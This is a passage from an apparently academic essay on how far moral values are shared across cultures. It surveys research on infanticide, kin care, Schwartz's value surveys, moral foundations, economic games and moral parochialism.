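For their book *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched the same standard sample of 60 societies that Curry and colleagues later used, and found mentions of infanticide in 39. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping kin in 47, so at least 26 societies (47 + 39 − 60) have records of both.

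The records for 35 of these societies also describe the circumstances in which people killed infants. Most of the 112 circumstances Daly and Wilson listed fall into three groups: the husband was not the father, the baby was deformed or very ill, or the mother would have struggled to raise it. In the last group, for example, the mother had twins, had no husband or was still nursing an older child. Brewis cites a separate cross-cultural survey in which the most common reasons were similar: illegitimacy, physical defects and family planning.

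Hamilton's rule can make sense of cases in which two children compete for care. Suppose a mother is nursing a two-year-old who has a 90% chance of growing up. If she also nurses a newborn, the newborn has a 30% chance and the older child's chance falls to 50%. She can expect 0.8 surviving children if she keeps both and 0.9 if she keeps only the older one. She has no reason to prefer either child based on relatedness, since she is equally related to both.

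Some parents have described their choice in much the same way. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) quotes an Aché man, Kuchingi, whose mother killed the brother born soon after him. Others had told her that she would not have enough milk for Kuchingi and must feed him first. The same essay describes a Yanomamö mother in the Amazon who killed her newborn because keeping it would have meant weaning her son dangerously early. Both mothers put one child ahead of another, so their cases support Hume's interpretation of infanticide better than the reply he took from Plutarch does.

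The timing of infanticide suggests that it also matters whom a moral rule protects. Brewis reports that where a society permits infanticide, it almost always happens within a day or two of birth. Where it is allowed later, the limit tends to coincide with a ceremony that marks the child's passage to a new stage of life, and is rarely later than about age two. Many peoples do not regard a newborn as a full person, so a rule against killing one's children may not yet protect it. However, people may also have adopted this view because it made a painful choice easier to bear.

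Poor health and lack of food do not explain all infanticide. Brewis notes that the victims are more often girls, and parents have killed healthy daughters whom they could have fed. Anthropologists have attributed this to the economic value of sons or the loss of men in war, but these explanations are disputed. Whatever the cause, a preference for sons shows that social arrangements can strongly influence which children receive care.

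There is little evidence on how often any of this happened. Daly and Wilson, in *Killing Children*, note that ethnographies often describe when a society accepts infanticide but seldom count cases. The best numbers come from modern Western countries, where infanticide is a crime and officials investigate suspicious deaths. Vance and Shackelford (2021), in *Martin Daly and Margo Wilson*, summarise Daly and Wilson's finding that mothers are much more likely to kill an infant if they are young or unmarried. These circumstances resemble those in the ethnographies, even though custom and law in these countries forbid infanticide.

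This resemblance does not show that women have an evolved mechanism for deciding when to give up a baby, because a desperate mother could reach the same decision by thinking about her prospects. Hrgović (2025), in *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, treats neglect and infanticide as ways parents adapt to hardship, but deliberately sets aside the psychological mechanisms. Such an explanation can cover both devotion and killing, so it is informative only if it predicts which parents will do which. The circumstances Daly and Wilson listed partly predict this, but they help much less in the case of the healthy daughters.

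### Grief in a Brazilian shantytown

In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued that maternal love as middle-class Westerners understand it is not a universal instinct, but depends on being able to expect that one's children will live. She worked in a shantytown in north-east Brazil where, by her account, the average woman had 9.5 pregnancies, 1.5 stillbirths and 3.5 children who died. She described mothers who held back their affection until a baby seemed likely to live. They gave less care to babies they thought lacked the will to survive, and showed little grief when those babies died.

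Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun replied in 1988 to her earlier publications. In their fieldwork in the region, they found that mothers went to great lengths to get treatment for sick children but often failed because of distance, cost and poor medical services. They also offered a different explanation for the dry eyes at funerals. Mothers believed that a dead infant became an angel, and that their tears would wet its wings and keep it from flying to heaven. A woman who held back her tears for this reason might have been grieving deeply.

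Neither Scheper-Hughes nor her critics could observe the crucial events very well. Brewis notes that an underfed baby may die of diarrhoea, which makes it hard to tell how much the mother's behaviour contributed. She considers the evidence for selective neglect largely circumstantial or second-hand, and makes this criticism of both sides.

One of Scheper-Hughes's stories suggests that such detachment need not be permanent. She rescued a starving boy whose mother had given up on him, and returned him when he had recovered. Years later mother and son were close, and he called his mother his best friend. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it fits the idea that mothers delayed attachment because they expected their babies to die. That would still be a serious limit on maternal love, since the babies who most needed care were the least likely to get it.

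### Mothers and their helpers

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy offers a way to reconcile maternal devotion with this kind of detachment. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she argues that human children take so long to raise, and need so much food, that our female ancestors could rarely have managed alone. Fathers, grandmothers, older siblings and other group members helped feed and carry the young. Hrdy therefore expects a mother's commitment to a newborn to depend partly on how much help she is likely to get. The Nautilus article *Human Infanticide Signals a Lack of Social Support* applies her argument to infanticide.

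This theory explains why infanticide so often happens when the mother has no husband or family support. It also means that raising a child apart from its mother for much of the day is not in itself contrary to human nature. Shared care is probably very old, though societies differ in who provides it.

Relatedness still seems to influence who helps. *Post-marital residence patterns and the timing of reproduction* reports that a mother's relatives consistently tend to help more than the father's. Both sets of grandparents are equally related to the child, but only the mother's parents are also related to the mother. If she uses the energy their help saves her to have a child with another man, only her parents gain another grandchild. Habit or closeness could also explain this pattern, since a woman has usually known her own mother much longer than her mother-in-law.

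### The Ik

The strongest apparent exception to kin care is the Ik of north-eastern Uganda, as the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described them. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he portrayed a "loveless people" who turned their children out to fend for themselves at about the age of three. He thought scarcity had made selfishness part of their culture. He proposed that soldiers round them up in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, and scatter them far from home so that the culture would disappear. His fellow anthropologist Margaret Mead praised the book, and Richard Dawkins cited the Ik in *The Selfish Gene* as an example of how widely human cultures differ.

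Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, point out that Turnbull's visit coincided with the famine of 1965–66, in which several of the children and old people he knew starved to death. They accept that he may have seen the selfishness he described, but argue that it resulted from starvation, which left people too exhausted to cooperate. They compare this behavior to cannibalism during the Irish famine of the 1840s, which nobody regards as a feature of Irish culture.

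Later visitors described the Ik very differently. The linguist Bernd Heine, who did fieldwork among them in 1983, sometimes felt he was dealing with another people entirely. Townsend saw households share food every day, and the Ik told her that sharing matters most in the "hunger season", when stores run low. An Ik saying holds that it is good to share, and many Ik believe that earth spirits punish those who don't. The Ik also expect people to take in anyone in serious need of a home, especially friends and members of their parents' or in-laws' clans. One community permanently took in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a people who often raid the Ik.

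Townsend and colleagues also gave 120 Ik adults about a day's wage each and let them share it with an anonymous member of their community. In the plain version of the game, people gave away 23% on average. The average in 17 comparable studies elsewhere was about 35%, and the researchers calculated that a new study should find an average between 19% and 52%. The Ik were near the bottom of this range, which is wide enough to include a considerably less generous people. They gave significantly more when the instructions mentioned both a needy recipient and the spirits.

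The game tested generosity to strangers or neighbours, so it is not evidence of how the Ik treat their own children. Townsend's observations of daily life are better evidence against Turnbull's portrait. If Turnbull's account is accurate, extreme hunger can break down even the care of small children. But Townsend and colleagues found strong norms of sharing 50 years after the famine, so the breakdown had not become a lasting set of values.

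### The children's houses

The kibbutzim are a better test than famine of what people choose when they have enough to eat, because their founders tried to reorganise family life on principle. They wanted to free women for work, make the sexes equal and raise children who were loyal to the whole community. In most kibbutzim, babies moved into a children's house within weeks of birth and slept there every night. Trained caregivers looked after them, while parents typically spent a few hours with them in the late afternoon.

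The system lasted for decades, which shows that parents can accept an arrangement very different from the usual one. But over time mothers pressed for more contact with their babies and then for the children to sleep at home. Many of these women had grown up in children's houses themselves. Nearly all kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping by the end of the 1990s.

There is some evidence that the arrangement affected the children. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared kibbutz infants who slept in children's houses with infants who spent their days in similar group care but slept at home. They classed 48% of the first group and 80% of the second as securely attached to their mothers, meaning that the infants sought comfort from them after a short separation and were soon reassured. The families were not assigned at random, so other differences between them might have contributed,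 but the comparison suggests that sleeping away from home had more effect than group care during the day.

Parental preference may not fully explain why the kibbutzim returned to family sleeping. They also went through a financial crisis in the 1980s, lost much of their socialist commitment and built larger homes with room for children. Their members knew how other Israeli families lived, which may have influenced them too. The kibbutzim also never tried to abolish parenthood. Children knew who their parents were and saw them daily. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far parents will delegate care than of whether they could stop favouring their own children.

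### Doctrines of impartial care

Some thinkers have objected to favouring kin. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi taught that people should care for other families as they do for their own, because partiality led to feuds, robbery and war. He appealed partly to family feeling. He imagined a man who is leaving on a dangerous journey and must entrust his parents, wife and children to someone else. Mozi thought anyone in that position would choose a friend who practised impartial care. He still wanted children to honour their parents, and argued that those who cared for other people's parents would find others caring for theirs.

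His followers, the Mohists, formed a disciplined movement, and at least one of them, the leader Fu Tun, reportedly applied the doctrine to his own son. According to a Chinese compilation of the third century BCE, Fu Tun's only son killed a man. The king of Qin offered to spare the son because Fu Tun was old, but Fu Tun insisted on the execution, as Mohist law required. The compilers told the story as an example of exceptional impartiality, which suggests that they did not think most fathers would do the same.

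Another Mohist, Yi Zhi, gave his parents a lavish funeral although his school called for plain ones. He said that care should be equal for everyone but should begin with one's parents. In response, the Confucian philosopher Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. Mencius also complained that Mozi's teachings had spread throughout the world, so they clearly attracted many people. But the movement faded within about a century of China's unification in 221 BCE. War, politics and competition from other schools probably contributed, so its disappearance does not prove that people could not live by impartial care.

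Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, also gives relatives no special weight in principle. Following this reasoning, William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire threatened both Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, and a chambermaid, one should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. Godwin later gave more weight to family affections. Henry Sidgwick, a leading nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them, whose needs they know best. In everyday life, a utilitarian parent who accepts this will behave much like any other.

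No known society has ordinarily required people to treat their relatives and strangers with strict impartiality. Societies have been more willing to restrict favouritism towards kin in particular roles, as when a state forbids officials to give jobs to their relatives. Lawmakers who make such a rule accept that people will favour their families and try to keep this out of public business.

### A value with conditions

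In all these cases, people still thought it was good to care for the children they had accepted. Parents who killed a newborn often did so to protect another child. Kibbutz parents kept visiting their children, and the Ik praise sharing today. Even Mozi relied on his listeners' love for their families. These cases are good evidence that the concern is shared across cultures, and the evidence on kin recognition gives some reason to think that evolved mental architecture helps cause it.

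But this concern may not extend to a baby whom others do not yet consider a person, and people can rank a daughter below a son or a sickly infant below a healthy one. People also develop some of the feelings they have for kin towards whomever they grow up with, so a change in how a society raises children can change whom people feel this way about. Kin care thus resembles one of Brown's conditional universals more than a fixed amount of devotion to every child.

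## How much do people's values differ between and within societies?

Ethnographies reveal little about how strongly people hold the values their society praises, or how much they disagree with one another. Surveys in which thousands of people rate the same list of values can measure both, and studies of behaviour can partly check the answers.

### Ten values in a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed some of the most widely used of these questionnaires. He reasoned that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups going, and he derived ten broad values from these requirements. In *Basic Human Values*, he describes these values as orientations that people in all cultures recognise.

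Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, because acting on one value makes some of the others easier to pursue and some harder. A manager who wants to outdo her colleagues (achievement) will find it useful to have authority over them (power), but may find it hard to treat their interests as equal to her own (universalism). Achievement and power are therefore next to each other on the circle, and universalism is on the far side. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and new experience, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, which favour order and self-restraint.

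To test the theory, Schwartz had people rate 56 or 57 specific values, such as wealth, honesty and pleasure, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). He then used multidimensional scaling, which maps the items, placing two close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the theory is right, the ten values should occupy separate regions of the map in the predicted order.

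*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) presented the early evidence, which came from 97 samples in 44 countries. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that separate analyses in 47 cultures supported the distinction between the ten values. Researchers in 18 countries added up to six values that they thought the list had missed, but these grouped with the existing ten and revealed no new kind of goal. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested a version with 19 narrower values in 49 cultural groups, and the map across groups reproduced the predicted order perfectly. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese translation measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 people.

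Schwartz's circle of values shows which values go together, not how highly people rate them. A city of stockbrokers and a monastery could both fit the circle, as long as the people within each who cared more about power also cared less about universalism.

### A common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi also compared the ratings themselves, using samples of the general population in 13 nations, teachers in 56 and college students in 54, for a total of 63 nations. The average rankings were almost the same.

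| Value | What it includes | General samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | honesty, loyalty, helping those close to you | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | freedom, choosing one's own goals | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | safety, social order | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | obedience, politeness | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
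| Hedonism | pleasure, enjoying life | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | excitement, variety | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | devoutness, respect for custom | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | wealth, authority | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings of the ten values with the average ratings in the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. However, groups can rank values very similarly and still differ in how strongly they hold them. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers caring more about tradition and students more about pleasure.

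The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In all the black African samples, people rated conformity as the most important value and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The answers in some of these samples were unreliable, but the African nations agreed closely with one another (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students), so they seem to have a different ranking and not just noisier data. The 13 general samples did not show this pattern because the only African one consisted of employed white South Africans.

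Galton's problem arises here too, because neighbouring countries may have copied one another. Schwartz and Bardi reasoned that such copying would make countries resemble their own region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the regional correlations were on average only 0.01 higher than the worldwide ones. This is good evidence against copying between neighbours, but it doesn't rule out the worldwide spread of ideas through schools, churches and the media.

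People may also understate how much they want wealth and authority. Schwartz and Bardi point out that value ratings predict behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, and that in Finland and Israel people who were keen to look good did not rate values as more important. These findings show that the ratings are informative, but they are weaker evidence that power really ranks last. If everyone understated their interest in power by the same amount, the ratings would still predict who pursued it most.

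### How much of the variation lies between countries?

To compare differences between countries with differences between individuals, researchers calculate

between-country share = between-country variance / total variance

where the total is the variance of the country averages plus the variance among people within each country.

Suppose the total variance in scores is 100, with 10 between countries and 90 within them. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is then √10 ≈ 3.2 points for country averages and √90 ≈ 9.5 points for people in the same country. If two countries' averages are 3.2 points apart and we pick one person at random from each, the difference between their scores will average 3.2 points, with a standard deviation of √(90 + 90) ≈ 13.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the person from the country with the higher average will outscore the other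 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

Even with a share of 10%, countries at opposite extremes can differ greatly. If their averages are four between-country standard deviations apart, the 59% becomes 83%. Even the smaller gap could have political effects. If everyone in the first two countries who scored above the midpoint between the two averages voted for a law, and everyone else voted against it, the law would get about 57% of the vote in one country and 43% in the other.

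Fischer and Schwartz (*Whence differences in value priorities?*, 2011) used three datasets, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries, to examine how much of the variation in values lies between countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value shared within cultures but not across them, which fits its unusual position in the African samples.

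The share depends heavily on the subject, however. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, analysed 243 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, using representative samples from 59 countries. On average, a person's country accounted for 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. Views on the importance of family hardly differed between countries. With a share of 31%, the figure in the example above for two countries one between-country standard deviation apart would be 68% instead of 59%. The supplement to the 60-society study shows a similar contrast between views on sexual matters and views on cooperation.

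Country accounted for no more than half of the variation on any question. When the researchers added a survey with many more European countries, the new between-country shares correlated at only 0.60 with the old ones. A value's between-country share therefore depends on which countries are surveyed and when.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), by Armin Falk and colleagues, found shares in the lower part of this range for a different set of traits. For their Global Preference Survey, they questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk, trust, altruism and two kinds of reciprocity, returning favours and taking revenge. One question asked how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros (or a comparable local sum) people would give to a good cause. Country accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness to take revenge, 12% in altruism and 14% in patience. They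 had chosen questions whose answers best predicted what students in Bonn did with real money, so the answers should be a better guide to behaviour than ratings of abstract words, at least in Germany.

Careless or inconsistent answers make all these between-country shares look smaller than they are, because random error adds to the variation between individuals but largely averages out across a country. If 40% of the variance within countries were error, a measured share of 10% would correspond to a true share of about 16%, since 10/(10 + 0.6 × 90) ≈ 0.16.

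A low share means that people disagree with their compatriots almost as much as with foreigners, not that they agree. A country's values could therefore change a good deal without anyone acquiring a value new to it, if people now in the minority gained influence or had more children.

### Moral foundations

Many of Schwartz's values, such as pleasure and excitement, have little to do with morality. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, deals specifically with moral concerns. It grew out of the anthropologist Richard Shweder's work in India and the United States. Shweder argued that Americans judged actions mainly by how they affected individuals and their rights, while Indians also appealed to duties to the community and to a sacred order.

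The original version of moral foundations theory has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, each is an evolved psychological mechanism, and cultures differ in how much they rely on it. Bentahila and colleagues describe the image of a stereo equaliser, on which each culture sets the same five sliders at different levels. In an early comparison they review, participants from Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity.

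Atari, Haidt and colleagues designed the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* to work better outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They split fairness into equality (giving everyone the same) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). Their early results from 840 people in the United States and India show why the split was necessary. On the old fairness scale, the two countries had almost identical averages, 3.59 and 3.56 out of 5. But Indians agreed more strongly that the world would be better if everybody earned the same, averaging 3.40 against 2.43 for Americans. That gap is 0.72 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Indian would favour equal incomes more than a randomly chosen American about 69% of the time.

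The two countries differed much less on care. On 12 of the 15 statements about it, their averages were less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Most people in both countries said it bothered them to see someone get hurt.

Atari and colleagues then gave the revised questionnaire to about 3,900 people in 19 nations, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Russia. Of the moral foundations, purity varied most between nations. The purity statements concern chastity, disgusting acts and treating the body as sacred, so the result fits the large differences in views on sex and religion in the World Values Survey.

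### Can we trust the answers?

A common problem with questionnaires is that some people tend to agree with any statement, which may have exaggerated some of the differences between Americans and Indians. Indians agreed more than Americans that everyone in a fair society should end up with about the same amount of money (3.27 against 2.40), but also that people who work harder should end up richer (3.84 against 3.35). They were even somewhat more likely to agree that another person's suffering was not their problem, although they answered most other statements about care much as Americans did. Some people may hold both views about money, but a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements would produce the same pattern. Schwartz and Bardi guarded against this tendency by adjusting each sample to the same overall average, so that only the relative importance of the values counted.

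Translation also makes societies harder to compare. Schwartz and Bardi's surveys existed in 39 languages, and translators checked each version by translating it back, but people in two countries may still attach different meanings to the same rating. Researchers who tested a 21-question version in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values instead of ten. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that they could not show that equal scores meant equal levels of even those seven. A one-point difference may mean the same thing in every country, while people in one country score higher than people in another who hold a value equally strongly. In that case, researchers could compare people within each country but not the countries' average scores.

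People may also rate themselves against their neighbours. A woman who prays once a day might call herself very devout in a secular city but not in a village where everyone prays five times. If most people answer like this, two countries with very different levels of devotion could get the same average, and the estimated share of variation between countries would be too low. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and concluded that it did not explain their results. Questions about specific amounts, such as how much of 1,000 euros to give away, are less prone to this problem.

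Survey results also depend on who answers. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"* used online responses from 8,883 people in 33 countries, nearly all of them college students. Palikot and colleagues argue that universities encourage a similar outlook everywhere, so differences among students probably hold for whole populations, but similarities may not. Surveys with representative samples have also found most of the variation within countries, so student samples alone are unlikely to explain that finding. But online studies still leave out people without internet access, and Schwartz and Bardi accept that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit part of the world's population. The small foraging and herding societies that make up much of the ethnographic record hardly appear in any of these surveys.

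The choice of questions may matter even more. The largest differences in the student survey were in religion, family roles and living arrangements, nationalism and everyday norms, not in the abstract values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. People who all rate "family" as very important may disagree about whether a daughter should be allowed to choose her husband. The shares for abstract values are low partly because researchers ask about broad concerns but not about how people apply them.

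### Sharing money with strangers

Experiments with real money have included some of the peoples that surveys miss. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with a second, usually anonymous player. If the second player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

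Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers play this game for a day's wage or more, and reported the results in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. Students in industrial societies typically offer about 44%. No society fitted the prediction that people would act selfishly, but the differences between these societies were far greater than those experimenters had found among students in different countries.

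Responses to the offers varied too. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, however low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half the money, apparently because in their societies accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver.

A society's average offer varied with how much its people bought and sold in markets and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating with people outside the family. In Lamalera, for example, crews hunt whales together and divide the meat by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families can largely support themselves. In an early analysis, these two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between societies. An individual's age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict their offer.

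This result could easily have been a fluke, because the study covered only 15 societies and the researchers had ranked them partly by their own judgment. But Henrich and colleagues found the link with markets again in 2010, this time using the share of its food that each household bought as the measure. They also found that followers of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, made higher offers. Neither study shows that trade makes people fairer, because fair-minded people may also find it easier to trade.

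### Passing the knife

Everyday help looks much more uniform. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (2023), Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues studied 41 hours of video of 363 people cooking, eating, working and talking with relatives and friends. The people spoke Cha'palaa (in Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (in northern Australia), Polish, Russian or Siwu (in Ghana). The researchers looked for moments when someone asked for immediate help or visibly needed it, for example because they couldn't reach a light switch.

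Such moments occurred about once every 2.3 minutes. Of the 950 whose outcome the researchers could classify, people helped in 752 (79%), refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. In every language, people helped far more often than they refused. When they refused, they gave a reason about three-quarters of the time, often without saying "no", but they almost never explained why they were helping.

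Responses to requests differed in some ways between cultures. The odds that Murrinhpatha speakers would ignore a request were about three times the average. One of the researchers suggests this may be a polite way to deal with constant demands for goods and favours. English and Italian speakers were more likely to say something like "sure" before they helped. Relatives were no more likely than friends to ask for help or to get it. This is consistent with the evidence on kin care, since passing a knife takes so little effort that even a small chance of a returned favour would make it worthwhile.

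The evidence for this uniformity is limited. Speakers of four of the eight languages live in Europe or the United States. Murrinhpatha speakers refused only six times and Cha'palaa speakers only seven, which is too few to reveal moderate differences in how people refuse. People also tend not to ask for things they expect others to refuse, so two societies could have the same rate of compliance even if people in one felt free to ask for much more.

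Rossi and colleagues attribute the contrast with the economic games mainly to the games' higher stakes and anonymity. Giving away half a day's wage is a real sacrifice, and an anonymous recipient can neither return the favour nor complain about a refusal. Refusing a friend in the kitchen would save almost nothing and might cause offence.

The games are unfamiliar, which probably adds to the differences. Nobody has a custom for dividing an experimenter's money, so players may follow the most similar custom they know, such as sharing a whale or accepting a gift that must be repaid, and these customs differ between societies. The Ik gave more in a similar game when the instructions mentioned a needy recipient and the earth spirits, which suggests that the same people can look more or less generous depending on what the game reminds them of.

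The questionnaire results also fit the kitchen videos better than they fit the games. Benevolence came first in most countries, but Schwartz defines it as concern for the people one is in regular contact with. The videos show such people, and they nearly always got help. An anonymous partner in a game may not count as one of them, and how much people owe such a partner seems to vary much more.

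## Where have societies disagreed most, across places and centuries?

History suggests that societies have disagreed most about whom their moral rules protect. Many peoples who punished theft and murder among themselves also bought and sold captives, or honoured young men for bringing back strangers' heads. This fits the finding that people treat anonymous partners less uniformly than they treat friends at home. Yet when researchers ask people today about distant victims and foreigners, the answers differ surprisingly little between societies.

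### Are distant wrongs less wrong?

Condemning a wrongdoer can make enemies, and the main benefit is a better reputation among one's neighbours. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) therefore predicted that people would judge wrongs less severely if they happened long ago or far away, a tendency they call moral parochialism. They also expected milder judgments when a local authority approved of the act. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, by contrast, had argued that adults regard rules about harm, rights and justice as binding at all times and places, whatever anyone in authority says.

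Fessler and colleagues read seven short stories to 237 adults. The stories included a man stealing a stranger's money, a man beating his wife without provocation and a man raping a woman he doesn't know. The participants came from a Ukrainian village, two Californian cities and five small-scale societies: the Tsimane' and Shuar of South America, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Melanesia and the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji. They rated each act by pointing to one of five marks on a scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Then they judged each act again, supposing first that an authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened in a distant society.

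In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval clearly softened judgments in four societies, while in the other three the effect was weaker and may have been due to chance. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal under all three conditions, Californians less, and Yasawans only a little.

Piazza and Sousa (2016) pointed out in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* that most answers had not softened. Depending on the society and the supposition, 56% to 83% were at least as harsh as before, and 77% to 98% of the answers that began on the bad side of the scale stayed there. The original team replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues, 2016) that they had predicted only that condemnation would weaken, not disappear. By their count, over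 nine times as many people softened as hardened when the act was long past, and over eleven times as many when it was far away. When they reduced the scale to "wrong" and "not wrong", as their critics preferred, the effect still appeared in six of the seven societies.

Both sides can be right, because one described the direction of the changes and the other their frequency. A later study gives a better idea of their size. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked people in Seoul and Los Angeles to rate six of the stories on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant neither good nor bad. When the acts took place far away, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul, so people in both cities still thought the acts very bad. Some of them may also have been guessing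 what people in that distant place would think, which Fessler and colleagues could not rule out.

*Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021) also supports Piazza and Sousa. When an act was clearly unjust, most participants considered it a fact that the act was wrong, and not just in their own society.

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, studied scope in behaviour. Their 18,411 participants played a game in which each player had ten units of money and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. If both players gave everything, each ended up with 20, but a player earned more by keeping the money, whatever the partner did. Each participant made 12 such decisions, with partners who were compatriots, foreigners or people of unknown nationality.

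On average, people in every nation gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42. But it was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and hardly varied between nations. The standard deviation of this favouritism was 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them, so differences between nations accounted for only about 1% of the variance (0.13² / (0.13² + 1.25²) ≈ 0.01). Inconsistent answers probably make this figure too low, as with the surveys of values.

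Most participants played for imaginary money, although real payments made no difference in the three countries where Romano and colleagues tried them. They also note that earlier experiments in less industrialised societies found larger differences in favouritism. Players could decline to help a foreigner but could not rob or enslave one.

### Accidents and excuses

Societies also differ over how much it matters whether a wrongdoer acted on purpose. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told 322 people in ten societies stories about a man who hits someone, takes another person's bag, poisons a village's water or eats a forbidden food. He acts on purpose in some versions and by accident in others. Other versions don't state his intention but give him a motive for or against the act.

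Across the ten societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were about 5 times as high when there were signs that the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for eating the forbidden food. Intent had its largest effects in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It made no significant difference overall in Yasawa or among the Himba, herders in southern Africa.

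Barrett and colleagues then varied the man's excuse for hitting someone. People in every society were lenient if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity or an honest mistake made people much more lenient in Los Angeles but not at all in Yasawa. No society excused him for sincerely believing that it is good to hit weak people to toughen them up.

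The anthropologist Dan Sperber was unconvinced. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture, 2016), he noted that the Yasawans had judged everything from theft to poisoning equally mildly, and suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied in the comments that different interpretations of the stories might explain some or even all of the variation. But the Yasawans' judgements did vary with self-defence and necessity, so they were not pointing to the middle every time.

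Barrett himself later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes a search of ethnographies that found some form of strict liability in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. Under strict liability, the penalty is the same whether or not the harm was an accident. In these societies it usually applied to killings. But American law also imposes strict liability, for example on people whose wild animals injure someone. And a person who poisons a well by mistake may look careless to people who depend on scarce water and think nobody should put anything in a well. Barrett and Saxe conclude that no known society ignores states of mind, and that states of mind matter less in the same kinds of situations everywhere.

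In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people in much of Madagascar believe incest brings failed crops, miscarriages and the deaths of children, even if the couple didn't know they were related. The whole community has to help repair the damage through rituals. But the same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose, and Astuti and Bloch found that they understand the distinction in cases of incest too. Their factual beliefs explain much of their apparent indifference to intent, because if incest did ruin the harvest, somebody would have to put things right regardless of who was to blame.

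### Killing and owning people

Societies in the ethnographic record are split almost evenly on whether revenge killing is legitimate. Curry and colleagues cite a survey in which people regarded vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and as a moral duty in 38. Barrett and Saxe note that in many feuding societies, the family could take revenge even for an accident or a killing in self-defence. A feud could also draw in relatives who had known nothing about the original killing.

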